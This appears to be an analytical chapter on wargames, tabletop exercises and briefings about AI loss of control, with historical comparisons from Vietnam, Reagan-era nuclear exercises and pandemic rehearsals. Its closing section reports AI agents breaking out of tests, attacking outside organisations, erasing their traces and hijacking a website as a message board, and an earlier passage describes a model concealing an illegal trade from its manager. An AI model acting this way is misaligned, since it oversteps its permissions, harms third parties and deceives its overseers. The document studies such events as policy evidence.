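On 21 July 2026, members of the US House committees on homeland security and on competition with the Chinese Communist Party took part in a tabletop exercise run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes the exercise, which simulated a crisis over Taiwan in the summer of 2027. A bipartisan group played the US government, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing.

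Each side distributed a limited number of tokens among ten targets, including ports, railways, logistics software and the data that AI systems rely on. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The Americans spread their defences widely. The agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days, then moved on to commercial logistics services, and finally to the data and software used to schedule cargo.

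The rules favoured that outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side has 20 tokens and the defenders put two on every target. An attacker who moves second can put five tokens on each of four targets and win all of them. Real attackers often have the same advantage, so the rule is not unreasonable. But the players were outmanoeuvred partly because of the order of play, which makes their experience weaker evidence of China's capability. The game showed only that the agent could beat these players under these rules. CSIS concludes that it showed how well a trained agent can imitate Beijing, but that would require a comparison with how Beijing behaves.

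The published scenario does not include an American system escaping control, although such an event was in the news. CSIS opens its account with OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in and a speech the next day in which Xi Jinping presented China as the leader of a new global order in AI. It treats both the break-in, which was an accident in an American company's test, and the speech as signs that the United States needs to strengthen its cyber defences, and it presents the game against China as a response to that need.

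Many of the recommendations would help against either danger, including limiting AI agents' permissions, testing whether operators can return to an earlier version of a model, and keeping manual procedures ready. Players in Robot Insurgency favoured similar measures regardless of who was to blame. CSIS also wants Congress to test draft laws against an AI opponent, and the choice of opponent would matter more there. A law on shipping data might do well against an agent that imitates China, but a law on AI development would need a test in which the failure starts at home.

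This game is unusual because legislators played it, but the account includes no measurements of their opinions before or after. Members of a committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party presumably already had firm views about China, so what they said afterwards cannot show that the game produced those views.

### What random assignment can add

In all these exercises, it is hard to separate the effect of the scenario from the opinions players brought with them, but random assignment can help separate the two. In 2023 CSIS ran a game about a crisis between nuclear-armed rivals, randomly varied what players knew about the other side's AI, and compared their responses. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 107 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The researchers varied some details of the scenario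 and compared the experts' choices with those of language models in the same situation.

Neither game tests debiasing. Players who know different things about a rival's AI have good reason to act differently, so a difference between the groups need not mean that either was mistaken. The comparison with language models shows where people and models disagree, but a model's answers can't be used as the standard for judging whether people are right. A test of debiasing would have to give people the same evidence, score their answers against a known truth, and cover the danger from their own side's AI programme as well as from the rival.

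A wargame could do that if the designers left the cause of the crisis to chance. Suppose they write two endings to the same opening. In one, China carried out the attack, and in the other, an American system escaped. A coin decides which ending is true. The designers also decide how often each clue appears, and let players learn this from a file of earlier cases:

| Clue | Appears when China attacked | Appears when a home system escaped | Correct estimate after seeing it |
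|---|---|---|---|
| Code resembling that of a Chinese group | 60% | 40% | 60% China |
| Unexplained gaps in the home system's logs | 40% | 60% | 60% home system |

The clues are equally strong, so a player who puts China at 80% after the first clue but the home system at only 50% after the second is discounting the danger from home. Organisers could then show players their errors, give half the groups training, and run another round with new clues. If the trained groups came closer to 60% on both clues, the training would have made them more accurate. If they merely became readier to blame the home system, their answers to the first clue would show it.

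Such a game would measure the discount only in a fictional scenario. A minister might weigh two clues correctly in the game and still find an enemy more believable during a real emergency. Even so, the test would be stricter than any in the published games, and it would not require agreement on how likely a real catastrophe is.

The larger practical problem is sample size, because when people decide in teams, researchers have to count each team as one observation. If 120 experts play in teams of five, there are only 24 teams. With 12 teams playing each of two versions of the game, researchers could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 25% to 75% in the share of teams choosing to slow down.

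Individual answers are more useful, even though people in the same room influence each other. Detecting a rise in support from 45% to 55% would take 390 people per group if their answers were independent. If 12 people play in each game and their answers are slightly alike (a correlation of 0.1), it would take about 820 per group, or roughly 140 games in total. Most organisers could not run that many, but RAND has already run hundreds. If it had randomly assigned one of two scenarios to each game in a suitable set, and asked each player the same few questions before and after, it could have measured effects of this size. The results would mostly describe analysts and other experts, with officials as a minority.

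### Who chooses the danger

Published accounts of AI wargames mainly record what players recommended during the game. Most of the evidence about how players reacted comes from organisers who wanted the game to succeed. No published account compares players' estimates before and after a game with those of a control group, or traces a government decision to a game.

Another pattern appears when the scenarios are side by side:

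| Exercise | Where the danger comes from | Does the players' own side cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Advanced AI that any team may deploy | Yes, if that team deploys it unsafely |
| Robot Insurgency | Rogue AI agents | Their origin is unclear |
| Two Moonshots | A Chinese programme, then an American company's claim to have AGI | Possibly, if the company's system proves dangerous |
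| Cyber Surprise | A Chinese AI system and attacks of uncertain origin | No |
| Societal Warfare | A Chinese influence campaign | Only by giving people grievances to exploit |
| European exercises | Criminals using AI | Partly, because the government backed the model |
| Red Kraken | A Chinese cyberattack | No |

Four of the seven exercises give China the main role from the start. Only in Intelligence Rising can the players themselves cause a loss of control, and there is no sign that a national leader has played it. The seven are not a representative sample, since RAND alone has many scenarios. Rivals also do attack each other's networks, so governments have good reason to practise for it. Still, a leader who played one of the seven at random would be more likely to spend the time imagining what China might do than what their own programme might do. Picturing an event tends to make it seem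 more likely, so the exercise could increase the discount even if every detail about China were accurate.

The choice of scenario may itself reflect the discount. Officials who worry mainly about a rival will ask for games about the rival, which will give them more reason to worry about it. Donors who worry about AI itself can push the choice the other way. RAND paid for the Robot Insurgency games partly with gifts from donors including Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and Founders Pledge, all of whom support work on the risks of advanced AI. RAND says donors have no influence on its findings, and there is no reason to doubt that, but funding can still affect which exercises take place.

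The opening of a scenario can point players to a culprit even when the organiser leaves the cause uncertain. Robot Insurgency and Cyber Surprise both include a cyberattack that might be the work of China or of a rogue AI. In Robot Insurgency, the attack comes without warning, and players debated the cause and looked for measures that would work whatever it was. In Cyber Surprise, players first hear that China has made a breakthrough and that American spies are losing their access, and many then wanted to strike at the Chinese system. The scenarios differ in too many other ways to show that the opening caused the different responses. RAND could test this by randomly assigning groups to one of the two openings, giving them all the same attack and evidence, and asking each player who was responsible.

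## Nuclear, Vietnam and pandemic exercises and the decisions that followed

Governments have rehearsed catastrophes other than AI since at least the 1960s, and many of the papers are now public. For each of these older cases, we can ask who took part, what they said at the time, what the government decided afterwards, and what else could explain the decision. The last question is the hardest, because a president who changes course usually has several reasons and the organiser of an exercise tends to remember only one. Papers written at the time are therefore better evidence than memoirs written after the outcome was known.

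### The Sigma games and Vietnam

In early 1964 Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, argued that the United States could save South Vietnam by threatening to bomb the North. He thought North Vietnam's leaders would call off the insurgency to protect their new factories. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tested the idea in a game that April. Three teams of about 15 people took part, according to the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964). Most players were officers between lieutenant colonel and brigadier general, or civilians of similar rank.

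Harold Ford, a CIA officer who was at the game, recounts in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* that the American team bombed heavily, and the North absorbed the damage and increased its pressure on the South. The Americans could then widen the war, at the risk of bringing in China, or back down and lose prestige. The Joint Chiefs repeated the game in September with much more senior players, including the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and the head of the air force, Curtis LeMay, and it ended much the same way. In one of the games, American marines landed at Da Nang on 26 February 1965, ten days before the actual landing there on 8 March.

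Players disagreed about what they had learned. LeMay furiously accused the organisers of rigging the April game. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, report that Bundy and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, also attacked the games as useless and biased. George Ball, the under secretary of state, asked his superior why the government was still planning air strikes after a game had shown they would not work. Ball is the best example of someone using a game in a recommendation, but he probably had doubts already, because he had helped to survey the limited results of bombing Germany. In October he wrote a 67-page critique of Vietnam policy. William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and the official in charge of East Asian affairs, then circulated a paper with five options, which, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, did not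 try to answer all of Ball's arguments.

Sustained bombing began in March 1965. In meetings on 21 and 22 July, President Johnson decided to send large numbers of ground troops, and he announced the decision on 28 July. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* (1965) describes another Vietnam game, which began on 26 July, after the decision but before the announcement. The organisers had expected to discuss the results with senior officials for a few hours, but got 30 minutes.

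It isn't clear that the warning reached President Johnson. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past McNamara. Robert Johnson, a State Department official who led a related study with the same conclusion, thought the president had probably read that study, according to the Los Angeles Times' *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (1985). The president may not have needed the warning, because he already shared the players' view of bombing, but he took that view as a reason to fight on the ground. On 30 December 1964 he told his ambassador in Saigon that he had never felt the war would be won from the air, and that he was ready to send more troops instead.

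In the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), a recorded discussion among historians, Mark Moyar argues that Johnson expected a long and bloody war but thought that leaving would be worse. Many of his advisers believed that if South Vietnam fell, its neighbours would follow. If Moyar is right, Johnson knew the risk he was taking, and a more accurate estimate of the war's length and casualties would not have changed his decision.

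The games could not correct his view of defeat because they did not examine it. Jacquelyn Schneider, who chaired the discussion, said that most of the Sigma games took the domino theory for granted. The National Security Council had made the theory official policy in March 1964. Ford reports that the White House asked the CIA's Board of National Estimates for its opinion about ten weeks later, and that the board doubted whether any country except perhaps Cambodia would quickly follow. Historians still disagree about the theory, and Moyar thinks it was sound in 1965. Players spent days working out the harm escalation would do and almost no time on the harm from losing, although beliefs about defeat were keeping the United States in the war. An AI exercise would have the same gap if its players explored loss of control in detail but assumed that a Chinese lead meant domination.

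There was also no attractive alternative. Robert Johnson admitted that his group could not suggest any other strategy that might have prevented a communist victory. Moyar also complains that the Sigma games mostly tested gradual bombing, leaving out an all-out air campaign and an invasion of the North. A player could therefore finish the same game favouring either withdrawal or heavier attacks. Schneider and Ganz list John McCone, the CIA director, among those who lost confidence in bombing because of the games. Yet his former assistant recalled that he attended only one session and hated all wargames. In April 1965 McCone objected to the government's plans because he thought the bombing was too modest to make the North give in.

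A game may help a leader put off a decision. William Bundy later described the spring 1964 planning, which included the first of that year's games, as an "emotional safety valve" for officials who might otherwise have pressed the president to act before the November election. Schneider suspects this is why the Pentagon kept running games whose results it ignored. Bundy's remark is weak support for her theory because it was a recollection and covered the planning in general, not the games specifically.

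Officials who disregarded the Sigma games also disregarded written warnings from CIA analysts. Ford's *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* traces years in which the analysts doubted that military pressure alone could win the war. The failure of the games therefore doesn't show that wargames are a poor way to warn leaders.

### What Reagan saw

Ronald Reagan is the leader most often credited with learning from an exercise or a film. He called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983, but by January 1984 he was publicly urging dialogue with it. In the two years before January 1984, he faced the prospect of nuclear war in a briefing, an exercise, a film and a real scare.

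On 26 February 1982, officials briefed President Reagan on the American plans for nuclear war. The briefing outline, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, includes an estimate that a massive Soviet attack could kill 80 million Americans if the country had no civil defence. Thomas Reed, an aide who organised the briefing, had pressed for it that month in a memo, *President's Participation in March 1-5 Exercises* (Reed, 1982). He wrote that it would make the country and the president safer and help Reagan understand the upcoming exercise.

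That exercise, Ivy League 82, ran from 1 to 5 March. Former secretary of state William Rogers played the president, and the scenario included a surprise attack on Washington that killed the president. Reagan was scheduled to watch from the White House Situation Room on the first day and join a telephone call on the last. More than 20 years later, Reed wrote in a memoir that he had no doubt Reagan came to understand on that first day what a Soviet attack would be like. But Reed had arranged the event and was writing after the Cold War had ended. The National Security Archive's historians conclude that Reagan's opinion of the briefing and the exercise remains unknown.

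The nearest documented decision came in September 1982, when Reagan signed a directive on keeping the government running through a nuclear war, which included a plan to disperse and hide his potential successors. Officials had practised the plan in an exercise held alongside Ivy League. But they had been developing the idea since the Carter administration, so even this decision may owe little to what Reagan saw.

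*The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas, left better evidence because Reagan wrote about it in his diary the day he watched it, 10 October 1983, six weeks before ABC broadcast it. He wrote that it was very effective and left him "greatly depressed", and that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. On the outcome ladder, the entry clearly shows a reaction, but it contains no new estimate of the chance of war. Its recommendation supports both arming and avoiding conflict, and Reagan went on to do both. American nuclear missiles began arriving in West Germany in late November, as NATO had planned since 1979, and he gave his speech about dialogue in January.

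The public records of Proud Prophet, a Pentagon wargame held in mid-1983, don't fully support its reputation. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General John Vessey, were among the lead players. According to Paul Bracken, a scholar of nuclear strategy, they followed standard crisis policies and reached a nuclear war that killed half a billion people in the first exchanges. Bracken believes this sobered the administration. The National Security Archive notes that censors have removed most of the game's report and that nobody knows whether Weinberger ever told Reagan about it.

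In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which commanders practised the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence was already looking for signs of a surprise attack, and some Soviet officials may have feared that the exercise was cover for one. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports that a presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Able Archer is the closest of these cases to the problem of self-generated risk, because the danger the board identified came partly from America's own behaviour. NATO had not designed the exercise to teach Reagan anything, and what he learned from it came from intelligence about Soviet behaviour.

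On 18 November, a week after Able Archer ended, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that someone ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended one. The same day he had another briefing on the nuclear war plans, which he found sobering. The declassified outline shows that he had already had one in February 1982, although The Week's *The Soviet War Scare of 1983* describes a briefing around this time as his first. The diary entry may not have been about Able Archer, because the administration at first dismissed reports of a Soviet scare and took them more seriously only the following year.

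Historians disagree about why Reagan turned to negotiation. In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), Beth Fischer attributed the change to the events of autumn 1983, including the film, the briefing and Able Archer. But a directive Reagan signed that January had already made negotiation with the Soviet Union one of his aims, and he met the Soviet ambassador privately in February. He had also disliked nuclear weapons for years. Other possible reasons include the coming election and his belief that rearmament had strengthened his bargaining position. The National Security Archive (2014) notes that some people doubt there was a genuine war scare, and the historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack during the exercise. The film and the scare could have made Reagan pursue talks more urgently, but he had begun pursuing them before either.

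### A red team that raised the rival threat

In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, allowed outside experts to see the agency's secret evidence on Soviet forces and write a competing assessment. The outside experts were called Team B, and the agency's own analysts Team A. The best-known of Team B's three panels, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet intentions. It concluded that Soviet leaders wanted military superiority and were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war.

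The experiment was worth trying because American intelligence had underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build in the late 1960s, and a fresh look might have caught a similar mistake. But the panel consisted of people who already distrusted Soviet intentions. In 1978 a Senate committee criticised the choice of members because they represented only one segment of expert opinion.

Team B found no sign that the Soviet Union had a system for detecting American submarines by means other than sound. It suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one without the Americans noticing. That was possible, but the failure to find such a system should still have made the panel think it a little less likely that one existed.

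Team B expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had about 235, according to a 1993 comparison by the arms-control specialist Anne Cahn. An internal review found in 1989 that the CIA's estimates in those years had also exaggerated how quickly Soviet forces were modernising. So Team B, as the red team, argued for raising assessments that were already too high.

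Team B had little immediate effect on decisions. President Carter, who took office weeks after it reported, cancelled a new bomber in 1977 and signed an arms-control treaty with the Soviet Union in 1979. Several Team B members continued their campaign through the Committee on the Present Danger, a pressure group that Reagan also joined. As president, Reagan appointed many of the committee's members and greatly increased military spending. Team B helped give his supporters an argument for the increase, but he might well have done the same without it, because the Soviet Union had by then invaded Afghanistan and Carter had already begun to raise spending.

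### Dark Winter and the smallpox vaccine

On 22 and 23 June 2001, a group of research centres led by Johns Hopkins University's centre for civilian biodefence held the Dark Winter exercise near Washington. Former senator Sam Nunn played a president facing a smallpox attack on American shopping centres. Most other players were also former officials. In the scenario, the country had only 12 million doses of vaccine, which soon ran out. Nunn described the experience to Congress the following month and called for better preparation.

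The organisers assumed that 3,000 people caught smallpox in the attack and that each patient infected ten more. In their worst case that produced 3 million cases in the fourth round of infections:

| Each patient infects | First round | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people, as in Dark Winter | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Three people | 3,000 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 |

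Scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the lower figure in a study published later that year, after finding that patients in past outbreaks had usually infected fewer than two others. The organisers could reasonably plan for something worse, since few young Americans had any immunity. But most of the exercise's 3 million cases resulted from the organisers' higher figure, which the players had no way to question.

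In November 2001 the US government ordered 155 million more doses of smallpox vaccine, aiming to have enough for every American. At the end of 2002 President George W. Bush announced a plan to vaccinate soldiers and health workers. According to accounts published years later, Vice-President Dick Cheney watched a video about Dark Winter in September 2001, which is a plausible way for the exercise to have reached the White House.

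The attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters that killed five people that autumn are more obvious causes. The government had also signed its first contract for 40 million doses in September 2000, nine months before the exercise, so a supplier was already at work and officials could respond to a new fear by enlarging the order. Dark Winter may have helped to make smallpox the disease they worried about. The vaccination plan was less successful. The government had hoped to vaccinate about half a million health workers in the first phase, but fewer than 40,000 civilians had been vaccinated by the end of 2003. Many doubted that the threat justified the risk of side effects, and no smallpox attack occurred.

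### Rehearsing a pandemic

In October 2016 more than 950 people from the British government, the health service and local authorities took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a severe influenza pandemic. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans and resources were insufficient, and drew 22 lessons. One moment in the exercise seems to have made an impression on Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, who played himself. In 2023 he told the UK COVID-19 Inquiry that he had refused during the exercise to approve a plan to withdraw intensive care from patients.

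The exercise led to some action. In February 2017 ministers approved a programme of work, and officials drafted an emergency law that later formed a basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020. Other work, such as planning how care homes would cope with a surge of patients, moved much more slowly. The inquiry heard that only eight of the 22 lessons were complete by June 2020.

Heather Hallett, who chairs the inquiry, reported in 2024 that preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away from pandemic planning. Some former ministers replied that this work had also helped, for example by improving the supply of medicines. She found a deeper problem, which was that the government had concentrated on influenza. Carrying out every lesson from Cygnus would have left Britain better prepared for influenza rather than Covid-19. A smaller exercise earlier in 2016, called Alice,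 had featured a coronavirus. Its participants asked for a study of whether to quarantine people who had been in contact with patients, a question the government faced again in 2020.

The US Department of Health and Human Services ran the Crimson Contagion exercise between January and August 2019, with 12 states and many federal agencies. In the scenario, an influenza virus from China made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000. A draft report from that October describes confusion among agencies about who was in charge, a lack of money, and a shortage of American-made protective equipment, all of which recurred in 2020.

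It would be unfair to say that leaders ignored the exercise. COVID-19 reached the United States about three months after the draft, which was enough time to settle who was in charge but not to build factories. There is no record that President Trump took part. British ministers had more than three years after Cygnus and still left work unfinished, which is stronger evidence that a government can accept the lessons of an exercise without acting on them.

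### What the influential cases had in common

Three conditions might explain why policy changed after some exercises and not others. The leader may need to take part in person, have an affordable option ready, or already favour the policy that the lesson supports. The table applies these conditions to each case, with separate entries for Team B under two presidents.

| Case | Did the leader take part? | Was an affordable option ready? | Did the lesson suit a favoured policy? | What followed |
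|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma games, 1964 | No, but senior advisers did | No | No | Escalation |
| Ivy League, 1982 | Yes, as an observer | Yes, plans to protect successors | Yes | A directive on those plans |
| *The Day After*, 1983 | Yes, he watched it | Yes, talks | Yes, both arming and talking | Missiles in Europe, then a call for talks |
| Proud Prophet, 1983 | No, but the defence secretary did | Yes, talks | Yes, if the lesson was restraint | Nothing that records can confirm |
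| Able Archer, 1983 | No, he learned of the scare from intelligence | Yes, talks | Yes | A gradual move towards talks |
| Team B under Carter | No | No, new weapons were costly | No | Little at first |
| Team B under Reagan | No | No, but he was willing to pay | Yes | A military build-up |
| Dark Winter, 2001 | No | Yes, a vaccine contract | Yes, after September 2001 | Vaccine for the whole population |
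| Cygnus, 2016 | The health secretary did | For some lessons | Mostly not | A draft law, with most lessons unfinished |
| Crimson Contagion, 2019 | No | For some lessons | No | Little before COVID-19 |

Taking part seems to matter least. Team B's conclusions suited a president who had not been a member, and the government bought smallpox vaccine without any president having played Dark Winter. Several of Johnson's most powerful advisers played in September 1964 and still recommended escalation. The table can't rule out that playing in person would affect a head of government more than advisers. The only evidence on that comes from Reagan, who watched but didn't have to make a decision and live with its consequences.

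The case for having an affordable option ready is stronger, because Cygnus allows a comparison within a single exercise. The same ministers heard the lessons at about the same time, but officials finished the draft law, which cost little, while the harder work on social care fell behind. The law may also have been easier because one small team could write it. Dark Winter also fits this explanation, since the vaccine contract already existed. For AI, this would favour preparing the option before the briefing. A president who has just heard about loss of control could approve a drafted plan for outside testing in an afternoon, but could not negotiate a verified pause with China in that time.

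The third condition fits the table best. Team B is the most persuasive example, because the president changed between 1977 and 1981 while the report stayed the same. But historians often infer what a leader favoured from what the leader later did, so the condition will almost always seem to hold. To test it fairly, a researcher would have to identify the favoured policy from documents written before the exercise. Reagan's case passes that test because of his directive of January 1983. Bush's case is more doubtful, because the vaccine contract he expanded dated from the Clinton administration and is weak evidence of his own priorities.

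If the third condition is the right explanation, exercises mostly help leaders do what they already wanted, perhaps sooner or with more confidence. They would then do little to correct a leader who favours the wrong policy. But the table's ten rows are too few to separate the three conditions, which often occur together. For example, most of the lessons that suited a favoured policy also came with an affordable option.

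The cases also differ in where the danger came from. Team B and Dark Winter dealt with attacks by enemies. Both relied on exaggerated figures, and large programmes followed. The Sigma games, Cygnus and Crimson Contagion exposed weaknesses in a government's own plans, and leaders did much less in response, although the warnings proved largely right. The discount would produce this pattern, but there are other explanations. Buying bombers or vaccine is simpler than reorganising social care or giving up on an ally. The attacks of 2001 also gave officials a reason to fear terrorism that was unrelated to any game.

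### The exercises nobody remembers

These famous cases are a poor sample because people retell the story of an exercise when something dramatic happened afterwards. Admiral Chester Nimitz said after the Second World War that the Naval War College's games had prepared the navy for everything in the Pacific except the kamikaze attacks. The college had played hundreds of games in the two decades before the war, and some were bound to resemble what happened. Failures can become famous too, but usually only if the players' fears came true, as in Vietnam and with COVID-19. Few people write about a game whose players predicted a disaster that never came.

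Selective reporting can make exercises look influential when they are not. Suppose governments hold 200 exercises that have no influence, but in 40 cases the government would have done what the players recommended anyway. If historians write about 30 of those cases and ten of the other 160, a reader will find that leaders followed the advice in 30 cases out of 40, or 75%.

The Pentagon ran ten Sigma games between 1962 and 1967, but nearly all the discussion is about the two from 1964. Researchers at the Hoover Institution have not been able to find a 1963 game. Schneider, who has done much to revive interest in the series, warns against judging a game by whether its forecast came true. The people who ran Sigma guessed correctly about North Vietnam's determination and American public opinion, but she thinks another hundred or two hundred runs might have ended very differently.

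A better sample would include every senior or cabinet-level exercise from a given decade. The Joint War Games Agency wrote in 1965 that the government usually held three or four a year. A historian could record what the players recommended in each before looking up what the government did, then compare those decisions with ones on similar problems that nobody had gamed. Officials may still have chosen to game problems on which they were already thinking of changing course, which could bias the comparison.

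## AI briefings, demonstrations and incidents, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 researchers and campaigners have briefed presidents, ministers and legislators about losing control of AI, and in 2026 AI systems broke out of their developers' test environments. Many of the officials involved spoke in public within days, so we can often compare what they said and did before and after each event.

Political scientists call this kind of comparison process tracing. A researcher works back from a decision, step by step, looking for the evidence that a supposed cause should have left. Dates matter most, because a briefing cannot have led to a bill that the sponsor had already announced. As with the older exercises, statements from the time are better evidence than later accounts, and a draft that changed after the briefing would be better still. The main rival explanations here are lobbying, elections and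 the markets.

A president can call AI dangerous without giving anything up, and may please voters by doing so. Delaying a training run or accepting a binding limit means giving up time, money or part of a lead, so it is stronger evidence of what a leader believes. It doesn't show whether the belief is correct, since a needless pause means giving these up too.

### A film, a scenario and a campaign

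President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models to the government, and it defined dangerous models to include those that could evade human control through deception. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and that the film had given him more to worry about.

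The film may have strengthened an existing concern, but it can't have started the process. Biden joined a meeting with the heads of AI companies in May 2023. The film opened on 12 July, and nine days later the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies and said it was already developing an executive order. Reed mentioned other influences, including fake images of the president and his dog and a demonstration of voice cloning. President Reagan wrote down his reaction to *The Day After* on the day he saw it, whereas the story about Biden comes from an aide who was promoting the order. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

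Vice President JD Vance's case is better documented because he spoke for himself. In February 2025 he told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In April a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of a race with China that in one version ends with AI killing nearly everyone. Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the United States might have to pause, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

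Vance's tone had changed since Paris, but so had his audience and the question. The administration's AI plan, published that July, was titled *Winning the Race*. Vance may have taken the scenario seriously and still concluded that racing was safer, as some models of the race would predict. The scenario could also have made him more afraid of both China and AI.

Leticia García Martínez, who briefed legislators for the London campaign group ControlAI, wrote in May 2025 that she had met more than 70 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies since late 2024. The group asked them to support a statement that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should bring in binding rules for the most powerful systems. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed it.

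Dividing one figure by the other would not give a success rate, because the figures have different dates and people can sign without a briefing. Like the Harvard audience, those who accept a briefing may already be worried. ControlAI could have measured the effect of its briefings by listing legislators and inviting a random half, as the researchers in Brazil did with mayors.

A signature is a public recommendation, which puts it on the third rung of the outcome ladder. It does not commit anyone to vote for a particular bill, and most signatories had no control over the government's programme. Labour members risked especially little by signing, because their party's 2024 manifesto had already promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. The government had not introduced a bill to create those rules by the end of 2025.

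### Demonstrations

A demonstration gives officials a fact about a system as well as an opinion about it. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the testing organisation Apollo Research showed how GPT-4, acting as a trader for a fictional firm, used an illegal tip and then hid this from its manager. Governments at the summit signed a declaration that mentioned problems of control, but diplomats had negotiated the text beforehand, so the demonstration can't explain it. The demonstration showed what a model could do under pressure in a simulation, but not how often such things would happen in use.

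A more consequential demonstration came in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to carry out cyberattacks. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* describes how Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, helped lead the government's response and later implemented a June executive order meant to give officials more insight into models before their release. The timing and content of the executive order are consistent with the demonstration having prompted it. But officials could have supported it only because criminals or foreign spies might use such a model, without changing their estimate of the risk that AI would escape control. Officials also argued over how to increase oversight without burdening the companies, which suggests that the demonstration did not settle how much of a burden was acceptable.

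### A closed briefing at the Capitol

On 16 September 2026 the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and other specialists briefed members of Congress at Senator Bernie Sanders's invitation. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) listed Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, among the announced speakers. Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to set up safeguards (NDTV Profit, *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, 2026). He said that AI was now designing better AI and would get out of control unless people slowed down.

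Sanders had invited both parties, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came, according to an NBC report cited in SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026). Elizabeth Warren said afterwards that only the last few minutes remained to gain meaningful control of AI agents that were starting to copy themselves. Kennedy said that even a 1% chance of AI endangering humanity would be enough to take the risk seriously, but that Congress was not ready to attempt a global solution.

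Both senators sounded alarmed, but the bills that the briefing might have prompted were already planned. By 4 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). On 15 September, the day before the briefing, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Kennedy's plan for his own bill. Kennedy then tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it.

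The briefing may still have made Kennedy more determined, or given Warren a new argument. It is hard to tell, because there was no transcript or sworn testimony. HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026) notes that everything known about the meeting comes from what participants told journalists, and members who were unmoved had less reason to talk. Nobody appears to have asked those present to estimate the probability of catastrophe before or after the briefing. Kennedy's 1% was a threshold for acting, so it doesn't show whether he put the risk at 2% or 50%.

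### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to erase the traces of what they had done. At the end of July Anthropic announced that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In early September Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May and used it as a message board, and that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had hacked into an Australian government data portal, as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* recounts.

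These were only partial losses of control, because the operators eventually stopped the agents. They are still evidence about how well companies contain their systems, and a leader should revise their estimate of the risk in response. The size of the revision depends on how surprising the break-ins would have been if containment were generally sound.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader thinks there is a 20% chance that containment across the industry is weak. The chance of a serious break-in within the year is 60% if containment is weak and 15% if it is strong. After one break-in, the leader should put the chance of weakness at 50%, because the two explanations are now equally likely (20% of 60% and 80% of 15% are both 12%). A second, independent break-in would raise it to 80%. But if both came from the same fault at the same company, the second was likely anyway. If its chance,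 given the first, was 90% under weak containment and 60% under strong, the estimate should rise only to 60%. On this reasoning, Anthropic's disclosure should have raised leaders' estimates more than further disclosures from OpenAI. A leader who treated each headline as fresh evidence would have become too alarmed, while one who dismissed them all as one company's bad luck would not have been alarmed enough.

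The companies made the clearest sacrifices in response. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold until the 28th. Anthropic also suspended some risky training and outside cyber tests. When another OpenAI agent got past a network restriction on 20 September, OpenAI announced a broader pause, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it had shelved a model planned for October.

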